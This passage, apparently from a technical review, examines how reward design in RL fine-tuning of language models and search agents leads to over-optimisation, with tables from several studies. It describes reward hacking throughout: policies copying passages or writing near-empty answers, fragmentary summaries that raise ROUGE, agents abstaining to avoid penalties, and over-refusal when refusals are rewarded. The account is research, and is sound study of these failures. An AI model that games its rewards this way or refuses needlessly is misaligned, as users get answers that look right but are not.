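*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the steps. The formula, which physicists know as the Boltzmann distribution, is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language-model research largely rediscovered it.

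An invented example shows what the formula implies for faithfulness. Suppose a policy writes most answers in its own words, copies the passages in many others, and in a few says almost nothing, such as "The Harrow Bridge was opened and had a designer." The checker finds occasional errors in the answers written in the policy's own words, very few in the copied ones and none in the nearly empty ones. With β = 0.04, the value that Pham and colleagues use, the optimum is as follows.

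| Answer | Starting share | Reward | Multiplier, relative to own words | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own words | 60% | 0.85 | 1 | 7% |
| Copied | 38% | 0.97 | 20.1 | 84% |
| Empty | 2% | 1.00 | 42.5 | 9% |

Each value in the last column is the starting share times its multiplier, divided by the sum of these products. The average reward rises only from 0.90 to 0.96, but answers in the policy's own words nearly disappear. The checker has made no mistakes here, but the reward leaves out something readers want. A gap of 0.12 in the reward is three times β, which is enough to multiply the odds of copying by 20.

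A stronger penalty slows this down. At β = 0.4, the shares would be 52.5%, 44.9% and 2.5%, close to where they started. A weaker penalty speeds it up. At β = 0.01, copied and empty answers would each make up about half of the output, and below that the empty ones take over. No value of β shifts the policy towards answers in its own words, because the answer with the higher reward always gets the larger multiplier. A penalty of β = 0.4 would also equally slow a policy that was learning to make fewer errors.

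Experiments differ on how much this limit helps. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The policy ended closer to where it started, but at any given distance its gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. In the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, a penalty prevented a collapse in the true reward and allowed a small gain. The true reward was 16.4 for the base policy, 9.2 after training without a penalty and 16.8 with the best KL penalty. It reached 16.9 with a penalty based on χ² divergence, which grows much faster when the policy writes something that the base policy almost never would. When Pham and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of its sentences that were supported, copying stayed at its original level with a KL penalty, but refusals more than doubled.

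### Heavy tails, and proxies that nobody can hack

In the invented case, a large shift at least incurs a large penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this is not true for some rewards. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. The problem arises when X is heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx).

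The proof slightly raises the probability of answers whose reward is above a high threshold. Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³, so that rewards above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion. If the policy raises that probability to 1%, its average reward goes up by at least 10 and the divergence is about 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, raising the probability to one in 100,000 gives the same increase with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Raising the threshold further allows any increase in average reward with almost no divergence, while the answers are on average no more valuable than before. With an exponential tail, where the chance of a reward above x is e^(−x), raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 to 1% would require a divergence of about 10 nats, and using a higher threshold to get the same increase would not reduce it.

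If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, so heavy tails probably don't explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. They suspect that the independence assumption fails instead, and one of their counterexamples shows that a small violation is enough. In it, the proxy is right on average at every level of true value, but makes errors only on middling answers. Selecting for ever higher scores then picks middling answers whose scores are far too high, and the average true value falls back to where it began.

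A faithfulness score between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues name bounded rewards as a way to prevent the catastrophe. Under a KL penalty, a bound also keeps the optimum from raising any answer's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β), but at β = 0.04 that factor is 72 billion, which offers no practical protection. The reassuring theorem doesn't apply either, because it assumes a true value without a ceiling and errors unrelated to quality, and a checker's errors are likely to depend on how a sentence is written. In the invented case, every reward lay between 0.85 and 1, and copying still took over. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when rewards are only 0 or 1 and β is small, a model that can't represent the exact optimum will collapse onto a few passing answers.

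Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define a stronger guarantee, calling a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. Their definition can be illustrated with a robot that can clean any of three equally important rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a worse set of clean rooms never scores higher than a better one. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it becomes hackable, since a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen.

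Unlike this robot, which either cleans a room or doesn't, a language model assigns probabilities to many answers. When all such mixtures are available, the guarantee rarely holds. Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

The Harrow Bridge answers show why mixtures matter. Suppose A, the good paraphrase, is worth 1 to the reader, the empty D is worth 0.2 and the false B is worth 0. A perfect checker gives A and D a score of 1 and B a score of 0. It ties A with D but never ranks a worse answer above a better one. We can now compare two policies.

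| Policy | Average score | Average value to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes D | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Writes A 90% of the time and B 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first policy scores higher, although any reader would prefer the second. A tie between single answers has therefore led to a wrong ranking of policies.

Unlike the heavy-tail theorem, this result doesn't depend on the range of the reward, so it covers scores between 0 and 1. It requires a finite set of situations and actions, which holds for answers of limited length. But it only shows what could happen. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict, because it counts any badly ranked pair of policies, even pairs that training would never reach. A hackable proxy may work well for as long as anyone uses it, and a developer can only check whether it still does by measuring during training.

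### How developers detect it

The training reward rises whether or not the answers improve, so it can't be used to detect over-optimisation. That requires a held-out evaluator, meaning a checker, judge or human panel that assesses the policy but is never used to train it. If the reward and the held-out score rise together, the answers are probably improving. If the reward rises but the held-out score doesn't, training has gone on too long or was optimising for the wrong thing from the start.

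*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, reports a 476-step GRPO run in which the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged divergence from the starting model was only about 0.007 at step 45, so a small divergence did not show that training was safe. On a larger held-out set of 320 questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong after training, and only 4 went from wrong to right. The trained model's answers were also 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

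A held-out evaluator is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the reward. Pham and colleagues use a judge from a different model family than the checker that supplies the reward, and two further checkers. But these two checkers also passed copied sentences more readily than original ones in almost every case, so a policy that copied more could raise its score on all three checkers. An evaluator also loses some of its independence if a developer uses it to choose among many saved versions of the policy, because this is a form of best-of-n selection.

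Pham and colleagues also track quantities that no model has to judge, such as answer length, the share of words copied from the passages, refusals and empty sentences. In one of their runs, the reward rose from 87% to 99% while answers shrank from 74 words to 14. A word count would have revealed the problem without any checker. They also pair an error rate with a count of supported sentences in the policy's own words, because a policy can lower its error rate by writing less, but this would also lower the count.

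Human checks remain the best protection against errors that all the models share, but they have to cover answers that expose those errors. In a second experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues, the judge rewarded agreement with a user's mistaken belief. The base model was wrong on only 3.1% of the questions, so its answers rarely exposed the judge's fault. After 256 correct labels on such answers, a policy optimised against the corrected judge was still wrong more than 33% of the time. Their alternative method chose wrong answers for labelling half the time, and with those labels the policy was wrong 2.1% of the time. People who check a policy during training should therefore read its current answers, especially those with the highest scores.

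## What happened when models were trained on likeness to a reference

Researchers used ROUGE and BLEU as training rewards well before GRPO existed, mainly for summarisation and translation. Summarisation is closer to RAG because a summariser works from a source text and can contradict it.

### High ROUGE, broken sentences

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a model to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They first used supervised training to teach it to predict each next word of a reference summary, then switched to ROUGE-L as a reward. For each article, the model wrote one summary by choosing the most probable word at every step and another by sampling. The update made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L of the two, and less likely if it had the lower. There was no KL penalty. They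 also trained a version on both objectives at once.

Crowd workers then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five people rating each summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training with the ROUGE-L reward alone produced the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the worst summaries, many of which trailed off into fragments. One, about the racing driver Jenson Button, ends "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the supervised model's summary of the same article.

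The formula for ROUGE-L may explain why fragments raise the score. Adding a word that has a probability p of extending the match changes the F1 from 2 × LCS / (m + k) to an expected 2 × (LCS + p) / (m + k + 1), which is higher if p is greater than half the current F1. The trained model's average F1 was about 0.39, so an extra word raises the expected score if its chance of matching is above about one in five. Words like "in" and "and" may well have that chance, and ROUGE-L has no penalty for broken grammar. ROUGE-2 was no better as a reward. When Paulus and colleagues tried it, the summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

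Their repair was to minimise a weighted sum of the two losses:

γ × (ROUGE-L loss) + (1 − γ) × (next-word loss)

They set γ to 0.9984, but the two losses differ in scale, so this doesn't mean that next-word prediction had almost no influence. Combining the losses brought readability back to slightly above the supervised model's level and kept about 40% of the gain in ROUGE-L. Like a KL penalty, the next-word loss keeps the model's sentences normal, but it ties the model to the reference summaries instead of to its own starting point.

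The raters judged readability and relevance, so their scores don't show whether the mixture made the summaries more faithful. The summaries of the Button article give some reason to doubt that it did. According to the article, Button never started the race, and Lewis Hamilton had finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at every race that season. The ROUGE-L model's summary says Button finished ahead of Rosberg. The mixed model's summary reads much better, but it says Button was somebody's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain".

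### When the references are wrong, and when the summaries get good

Some of the reference summaries in that dataset were themselves unfaithful. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that people rated the first three sentences of an article at 6.23 out of 7 and the reference summary at only 5.54. Length explained only part of the gap. The researchers examined 20 cases in which the reference was rated at least three points lower. Ten of those references contained information that wasn't in the article, and 13 left out a key point. The likely cause is that the references were "highlights" from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. These 20 were among the worst of 143 cases, so they don't show how common the problem is. But wherever a reference adds information that isn't in its article, a ROUGE reward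 encourages the model to do the same.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n selection on Reddit posts, sampling up to 2,048 summaries of each post from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They scored the summaries with either ROUGE or one of three reward models trained on human preferences, and people compared the chosen summary with the reference. Selecting by ROUGE requires a reference, so it can't be used on a new post, but it shows how quality changes as selection gets stricter. With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than with any of the reward models.

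The same study measured how often ROUGE scores matched people's judgements of which of two summaries was better. When both summaries came from supervised models, they matched about 57% of the time. When both came from a model trained on human feedback, whose summaries people liked more, the figure fell to about 50%, no better than chance. A developer who tested ROUGE only on the supervised models would have found it mildly useful and missed this drop.

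### A ROUGE reward that made reports more accurate

The best result for ROUGE comes from medicine. In *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019) trained models to summarise a radiologist's detailed findings from a chest X-ray. Earlier work had found factual errors in about 30% of such machine-written summaries. ROUGE-L looks poorly suited to reducing these errors. In one of their examples, the patient has a collapsed lung (a pneumothorax), but a summary that states "no pneumothorax is observed" gets a ROUGE-L of 0.77, while a correct one gets 0.44.

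They therefore built a second reward. A rule-based program called CheXpert records which conditions from a fixed list, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, a summary describes as present. The reward is the share of conditions on which the model's and the radiologist's summaries agree, so missing a condition lowers the reward as much as inventing one. Every version of the training kept the next-word loss, as Paulus and colleagues had recommended. The table gives results for reports from two hospitals, Stanford and Rhode Island. Factual F1 measures agreement with the radiologist's summary on each condition, averaged over conditions.

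| Training | Stanford ROUGE-L | Stanford factual F1 | Rhode Island factual F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction only | 46.6 | 55.9 | 69.3 |
| Plus ROUGE-L reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 73.3 |
| Plus factual reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 75.4 |
| Plus both rewards | 49.3 | 64.5 | 74.8 |

At Stanford, the ROUGE-L reward alone produced 7.3 of the 10 points gained with the factual reward. Zhang and colleagues call this their most surprising result. It probably happened because the supervised model's main fault was vagueness. The model wrote "no significant interval change" in 34% of its summaries, whatever the findings were, while radiologists wrote it in 17% of theirs. A stock phrase shares few words with a specific reference, so it gets a low ROUGE score. The researchers also tried scores like BERTScore, but these worked poorly on radiology text because the models behind them were trained mostly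 on web pages and news.

Factual F1 also measures likeness to a reference. It used CheXpert to compare each summary with the radiologist's summary rather than with the findings, on which CheXpert was less accurate. A test with two radiologists gives better evidence about faithfulness. They read the full findings for 50 cases and compared summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They judged the summaries from the model trained with both rewards to be more correct and complete than the supervised model's in 31% of comparisons, less so in 14%, and tied in the rest. They preferred the supervised model's fluency in 33% of comparisons and the other model's in 7%. The test left out the model trained on ROUGE-L alone, so it is unknown how much of the improvement in correctness and completeness that reward could have produced by itself.

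Radiology summaries suit a likeness reward unusually well because an expert writes each reference from the findings that the model sees, and the summaries are short and can contain only a limited number of facts. The news highlights met each of these conditions less fully.

### BLEU matches a reward model

Two studies from 2025 used GRPO to train language models with rewards for likeness to a reference and reached opposite conclusions, even though they share an author, Yapei Chang.

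Chang and colleagues trained three models to follow general instructions, using BLEU as the only reward. They started with 50,000 prompts that already had reference answers, had the untrained model answer them all, and kept the 5,000 prompts where its answers had the lowest BLEU. For comparison, they separately trained the same models with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, with random rewards, and with ordinary supervised training on the references. Each score below is an average over four benchmarks, on a scale of 0 to 100, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

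| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| The developers' own instruction-tuned version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

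Training with BLEU as the reward came close to training with the reward model on Qwen2.5-7B and did slightly better on Llama. Scoring an answer with BLEU can also be about 48 times faster than with the reward model. Two annotators, both co-authors of the paper, compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7B models. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%.

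Training with BLEU did not bring back the fragments that Paulus and colleagues saw, but it looks less impressive next to supervised training. With as many steps as GRPO, supervised training on the references did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama. BLEU may therefore be an indirect way of learning what a model could learn directly from the references. GRPO also caused changes that are hard to explain by the reward. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references do. The model trained with a reward model tended to open with "Sure!" instead.

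### ROUGE and BERTScore make good models worse

Li and colleagues trained two smaller models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on about 30,000 open-ended questions and instructions. They compared four rewards: ROUGE-L; BERTScore; GRM-Llama-3B, a general reward model that scores an answer without a reference; and their own scorer, PrefBERT, a language model with 150 million parameters.

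PrefBERT learned from about 19,000 examples, each with a reference answer, another answer and a quality rating s from 1 to 5. Li and colleagues first convert the rating to a number between 0 and 1:

r = (s − 1) / 4

PrefBERT reads the two answers as a single text and turns them into an embedding h. It then predicts

r̂ = σ(w·h + b)

where w and b are learned weights and σ, as in DPO, keeps the result between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of (r̂ − r)². GRPO then uses r̂ as the reward. PrefBERT's input includes neither the question nor any evidence, so it is still a way of comparing an answer with a reference, but one that has learned from ratings which differences matter.

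GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. Four of the authors also rated the 3B models' answers to 150 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

| Training | 1.5B, GPT-4 | 3B, GPT-4 | 3B, people | 3B, words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
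| GRM-Llama-3B | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| Supervised | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

GPT-4 rated the models lower after training with either ROUGE-L or BERTScore than before. The 1.5B model's ratings fell the most. On the ELI5 questions from Reddit, the share of its answers that GPT-4 rated 4 or higher fell from 49% to 6% with ROUGE-L and to 1% with BERTScore.

The human ratings show less harm. People rated the 3B models trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore slightly higher than the untrained model, but the margins are too small to mean much on 150 prompts. They rated the PrefBERT model higher still. Its overall average in the table, 3.36, is probably a mistake, because it is lower than the averages the paper gives for all three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). PrefBERT's lead may therefore be larger than the table shows. There are no human ratings for the 1.5B models, so the evidence for the large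 declines comes only from GPT-4.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in many ways, and neither was designed to explain the other's results. Experiments support some of the possible explanations, but others are guesses.

**Quality of the references.** Chang and colleagues compared references from different sources by training Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 hard prompts. Their original references, a mixture of human and machine writing, gave an average score of 45.3. References from o4-mini, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek models gave between 41.2 and 42.9. Those from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 34.6, about the same as no training, although Gemini was a stronger model than Llama-3.1-8B. Length is a likely reason. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens, and the policy could write at most 512 during training, so it could not match their length. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

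Li and colleagues suggest that supervised training did badly partly because many of their reference answers came from Reddit and were casual and sometimes wrong. The 1.5B model's results fit this explanation, since its rating fell furthest on the Reddit questions. But the 3B model trained on ROUGE-L lost just as much (0.24 points) on Alpaca, a dataset whose references came from an OpenAI model. Since all the datasets were mixed in training, the Reddit answers could have affected performance on the others.

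Chang and colleagues began with pretrained models that had little practice in following instructions, so even a rough imitation of good answers was an improvement. Li and colleagues began with models already trained to follow instructions. Rewarding likeness to a reference pulls a model towards the reference, which is harmful if the model already writes better answers than the reference.

The supervised results support this explanation. Supervised training on the references raised Qwen2.5-7B from 34.3 to as much as 45.8 in one study and lowered the 3B model from 3.59 to 2.59 in the other. This training doesn't use ROUGE, BLEU or GRPO, so much of the disagreement probably comes from how good the references were compared with the model learning from them. This is still conjecture, because neither study used BLEU and good references on a fully instruction-tuned model. Chang and colleagues did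 give Llama some basic instruction training before using BLEU, and it still improved, but only by about three points.

**Hard prompts.** Choosing prompts with low initial BLEU helped. In a test with 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-7B reached 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones and 33.4 with the easiest, slightly below its starting score. The reward model did equally well whichever score was used to choose the hard prompts. Li and colleagues didn't select prompts by difficulty, so they may have missed some improvement. But that doesn't explain why their models got worse, since random prompts still raised the score by more than six points in the BLEU study.

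Chang and colleagues found that BLEU needed both its brevity penalty and its n-gram precision to agree well with human preferences, but they didn't train a model without the penalty. The penalty is unlikely to explain why the two studies got different results. When Chang and colleagues used BERTScore, which has no brevity penalty, as the reward with five references per prompt, the model reached 44.2, the same as with BLEU and five references. BERTScore ruined a 1.5B model in the other study but worked well on their 7B model, so the formula can't be the main difference.

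**Length bias in GPT-4's ratings.** Li and colleagues have good evidence that length affected GPT-4's ratings. The reward from GRM-Llama-3B rose with the length of the answer, and by step 60 the model trained on it was writing up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4 gave these answers 3.99, the highest rating of any 3B model they trained, while people gave them 2.55 and complained about the padding. The same bias could have lowered GPT-4's ratings of the models trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which wrote slightly shorter answers than before training, but nobody has tested this. In the BLEU study, the supervised Qwen2.5-7B wrote the longest answers after one pass through the data, averaging 947 tokens, but the judge scored it lower than the models trained on BLEU (686 tokens) and with the reward model (554).

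### "Grounded" in what?

Chang and colleagues also report that training with BLEU made answers "more factually grounded", a property that resembles faithfulness. They measured it with VeriScore, in which one model splits an answer into claims and another checks each claim against the top ten Google results for it. The score combines the share of claims that the results support with whether the answer contains enough supported claims. On two of three question sets, the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than the one trained with the reward model, by 89.0 to 87.0 and 54.2 to 50.5. On the third they were nearly equal, at 60.5 and 60.7.

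The models wrote these answers from memory, and Google supplied the evidence afterwards, so the result is about factual correctness. It also compares trained models only with each other, so it doesn't show that BLEU made the answers more accurate than they were before training. The checker was also noisy. In one printed example, it accepts the claim that Kane Tanaka, a Japanese woman born in 1903, "lived through the Great Depression" but rejects the claim that she "has lived through" it.

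Li and colleagues gave their models no passages either. The two studies are evidence that a likeness reward can improve general answer quality when the references are better than the model's own answers, but they don't show whether it reduces unsupported claims. A direct test would give the model retrieved passages, train it with BLEU or ROUGE as the reward, and check its claims against those passages before and after training. The radiologists' reading of 50 reports is closer to such a test than anything in the 2025 studies.

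### Search agents trained on word overlap

Systems that retrieve evidence are trained on likeness to a reference, usually with a simpler measure than ROUGE. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists two common rewards for the final answer. Exact match gives 1 if the answer matches the reference after minor clean-up, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words in any order, and combines word precision and recall with the same formula as BERTScore F1.

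*SAAS* (2026), which trains agents to avoid unnecessary searches, uses token F1 because it is smoother than a yes-or-no score. But token F1 can give a wrong answer more credit than a correct but incomplete one. If the stored answer is "4 May 1931", "1931" scores 0.5 and "4 May 1913" scores 0.67. Exact match gives both zero.

In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two rewards on Search-R1, the search agent described earlier. They trained it with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, and tested it on seven question-answering benchmarks.

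| Reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, token F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| Token F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Token F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

Training on token F1 gave a lower token F1 than training on exact match did, because the agent answered fewer and fewer questions. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly steady. Xu and colleagues explain that a missing answer and a wrong one both score zero, so the agent loses nothing by not answering. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same is true of exact match, which trained more stably. When they subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the agent gave no answer and another 0.1 if it never searched, token F1 became a better reward than exact match.

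Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, found the reverse when they trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with GRPO. They compared exact match, token F1, and token F1 with a minimum reward of 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer, using three random seeds for each. At the same training length, exact match was the worst reward with all three seeds, even when they measured success by exact match. The best of the nine runs raised average exact match from 0.092 to 0.352. They chose the best saved version of each model on the same questions they used to report results, which inflates all the scores but should not favour one reward much.

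A plausible reason is that GRPO gets no training signal from a question when all the answers get the same score. A weak model facing hard questions will often score zero on every answer under exact match, while token F1 can still score a near miss above a hopeless answer. It is less clear why the small agent never stopped answering. Jayadas and colleagues point out that plain token F1 had no protection against this in their runs either, and that token F1 also did better in an earlier experiment with a 7B model. They conclude that neither model size nor the minimum reward explains the difference, and they do not identify the cause.

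*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that a search agent can raise its token F1 without answering any better. Small evaluations also make comparisons between models harder to trust. The guide describes a 4B agent that seemed to match 7B models on a small validation set, but it corrected that result after larger tests with 500 questions.

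## Matching the answer key is not the same as being supported by the evidence

The rewards used to train search agents are based on an answer key, a list of reference answers. Jayadas and colleagues note that Search-R1 uses exact match and ReSearch, a similar agent, uses token F1. Neither reward depends on the retrieved passages, so a model can get full reward for a statement that its evidence doesn't support.

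Suppose we cut the second sentence of the Harrow Bridge passage, leaving only "The Harrow Bridge opened to traffic on 4 May 1931." The question is still when the bridge opened and who designed it, and the reference answer still names Ada Lindqvist as the designer. A model can now name her only from memory or by guessing.

| Answer | Faithful to the shortened passage? | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 and was designed by Ada Lindqvist." | No, the passage names no designer | 1.00 |
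| "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931 and was designed by Jonas Vell." | No, and the name is invented | 0.83 |
| "The Harrow Bridge opened in 1931, but the passage does not name its designer." | Yes | 0.46 |

The only faithful answer gets the lowest score. If the question asks only for the designer and the key is "Ada Lindqvist", the reply "The passage does not say" shares no words with the key, so it scores zero on ROUGE-L, token F1 and exact match.

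A reference answer goes beyond the retrieved evidence whenever the retriever misses something the answer needs. *Sufficient Context* (2024) used an automatic rater to find questions whose retrieved text was not enough to answer them. Models still answered 35% to 62% of these correctly, and the paper suggests this was mostly because they had already learned the answers in training. Scoring against an answer key would give all of these correct replies full marks. A reader may be glad of a correct answer wherever it came from, but rewarding it trains the model to fill gaps from memory, which produces wrong answers like Jonas Vell when memory fails.

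### Why guessing pays

Exact match scores a refusal 0, like a wrong answer. If a guess has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Even a guess with a one-in-a-hundred chance is therefore worth more than refusing.

GRPO turns this into steady pressure against refusals. Suppose a group of eight answers contains one lucky guess, four wrong guesses and three refusals. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the lucky guess gets an advantage of +2.65, while the wrong guesses and refusals each get −0.38. If none of the guesses is right, every advantage is zero. Training therefore discourages refusals whenever a guess succeeds and never encourages them.

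### Making a refusal worth more than an error

The simplest fix is to separate refusals from errors. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error. If a guess has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is higher than the reward for refusing only if p is above one half. The paper compares this with a two-way reward, which gives −1 to refusals as well as errors. The table shows averages over four question sets, in per cent, for models that received retrieved passages. Responses that are neither correct nor wrong are refusals.

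| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| | Two-way reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| | Three-way reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 38.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 |
| | Two-way reward | 47.9 | 50.1 | 2.0 |
| | Three-way reward | 37.6 | 14.6 | 47.8 |

The two-way reward almost eliminated refusals, as the calculation predicts. The three-way reward cut errors by more than half, but it lowered the share of correct answers by 8 to 10 points compared with the two-way reward, and Qwen ended up refusing nearly half the questions.

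Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an error does. Wei and colleagues also tried refusal rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, which move the break-even probability to 25% and 75%. On one question set, Llama refused 15.4% of questions with the negative reward, 24.0% with zero and 33.7% with the positive one. They recommend zero because it gave the best score, but their score is correct answers minus errors, which, like the zero reward, gives refusals no weight. If a refusal counted as half a correct answer, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher than the one trained with zero, 51.6 to 49.2.

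Rewarding refusals can also make an agent refuse far too often. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B search agents with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and a fixed amount for a refusal. A refusal reward of 0.05 should make an agent refuse only when its chance of success is below 5%, but without preparatory training, the agent refused 99.9% of questions.

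Zhang and colleagues point out that refusing is much easier than searching in several steps. GRPO's rescaling probably contributed too. In a group with seven wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal's reward of 0.05 produces an advantage of +2.65, the same as a correct answer with a reward of 1 would get in its place. An agent that rarely succeeds will produce many such groups early in training.

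Agents that had first learned to search from a stronger model's examples didn't collapse, but a fixed refusal reward of 0.2 lowered their correct answers from 55.2% to 48.8%. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the refusal reward separately for each question:

refusal reward = 1 − s^γ

Here s is the agent's earlier success rate on the question, and γ = 0.2 gave the best balance. Refusing a question that the agent used to get right half the time gives a reward of 0.13, and refusing one it got right 5% of the time gives 0.45. A further term lowers the reward if the agent refuses more often than these success rates predict. The resulting agent answered 52.9% of questions correctly and refused 19.2%. When it answered, it was right 66.2% of the time, up from 55.9%.

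*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* trains a model to estimate its probability of being correct and to abstain when that estimate falls below a threshold set by how much risk the user will accept.

All of these methods still use the answer key to decide what is correct. A model that has memorised Ada Lindqvist's name gets full reward for giving it, whether or not the passage includes its second sentence. The training teaches the model to refuse when its answer is likely to be wrong, which is different from refusing when the passages don't contain the answer.

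### Requiring citations

Some developers add a reward for citing the right passages. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-RL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on questions that need two or more passages, mixed with irrelevant ones. The reward is the sum of

- 5 if the answer exactly matches the reference,
- 5 × the share of relevant passages that the answer cites,
- −2 for each irrelevant passage that it cites, and
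- a smaller reward for correct formatting, or a penalty for excess text.

On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, the best version raised token F1 for answers from 25.9 to 47.2 and the matching score for citations from 25.4 to 64.5. Much of the gain in answer score came from formatting, since the formatting reward alone raised that score above 40. But it raised the citation score only to 42.2, so the citation reward did teach the model to pick out relevant passages.

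But it checks only which passages an answer cites, not whether they support the answer. If the dataset lists the shortened Harrow Bridge passage as relevant, "Ada Lindqvist" with a citation to it earns 10 points before formatting, while "The passage does not say" with the same citation earns 5. Post-rationalised citations, which a model adds to an answer it already had, also get full credit.

In RAG-RL's training data, the retrieved set always contained every passage needed to answer the question, so the model was never trained on a case like the shortened one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that real retrieval is less reliable and suggest training the model to reply "unanswerable" when the passages don't contain enough information.

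### Unsupported reasoning behind correct answers

Search agents write out their reasoning, which gives researchers another place to look for unsupported claims. Zhou and colleagues measure three links in the process:

- **Think–search:** does each search query follow from the gap in knowledge that the agent has just described?
- **Information–think:** does the reasoning after a search make proper use of what the search returned?
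- **Think–answer:** does the last piece of reasoning support the final answer?

On questions that need several documents, Search-R1 scored lowest on information–think, at 56%, compared with 82% for think–search and 77% for think–answer. Accuracy was a poor guide to the information–think score. On the same questions, a version of Search-R1 with an added formatting reward had almost the same exact-match accuracy (43.6% against 43.3%), but an information–think score of only 24%. This version often went straight to the next search without discussing the documents it had found. Another agent, DeSA-7B, had 42.4% accuracy and an information–think score of 16%.

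Zhou and colleagues then trained an agent, VERITAS-R1, with a reward that adds two of these links to exact match:

reward = 1.0 × exact match + 0.05 × information–think + 0.02 × think–answer

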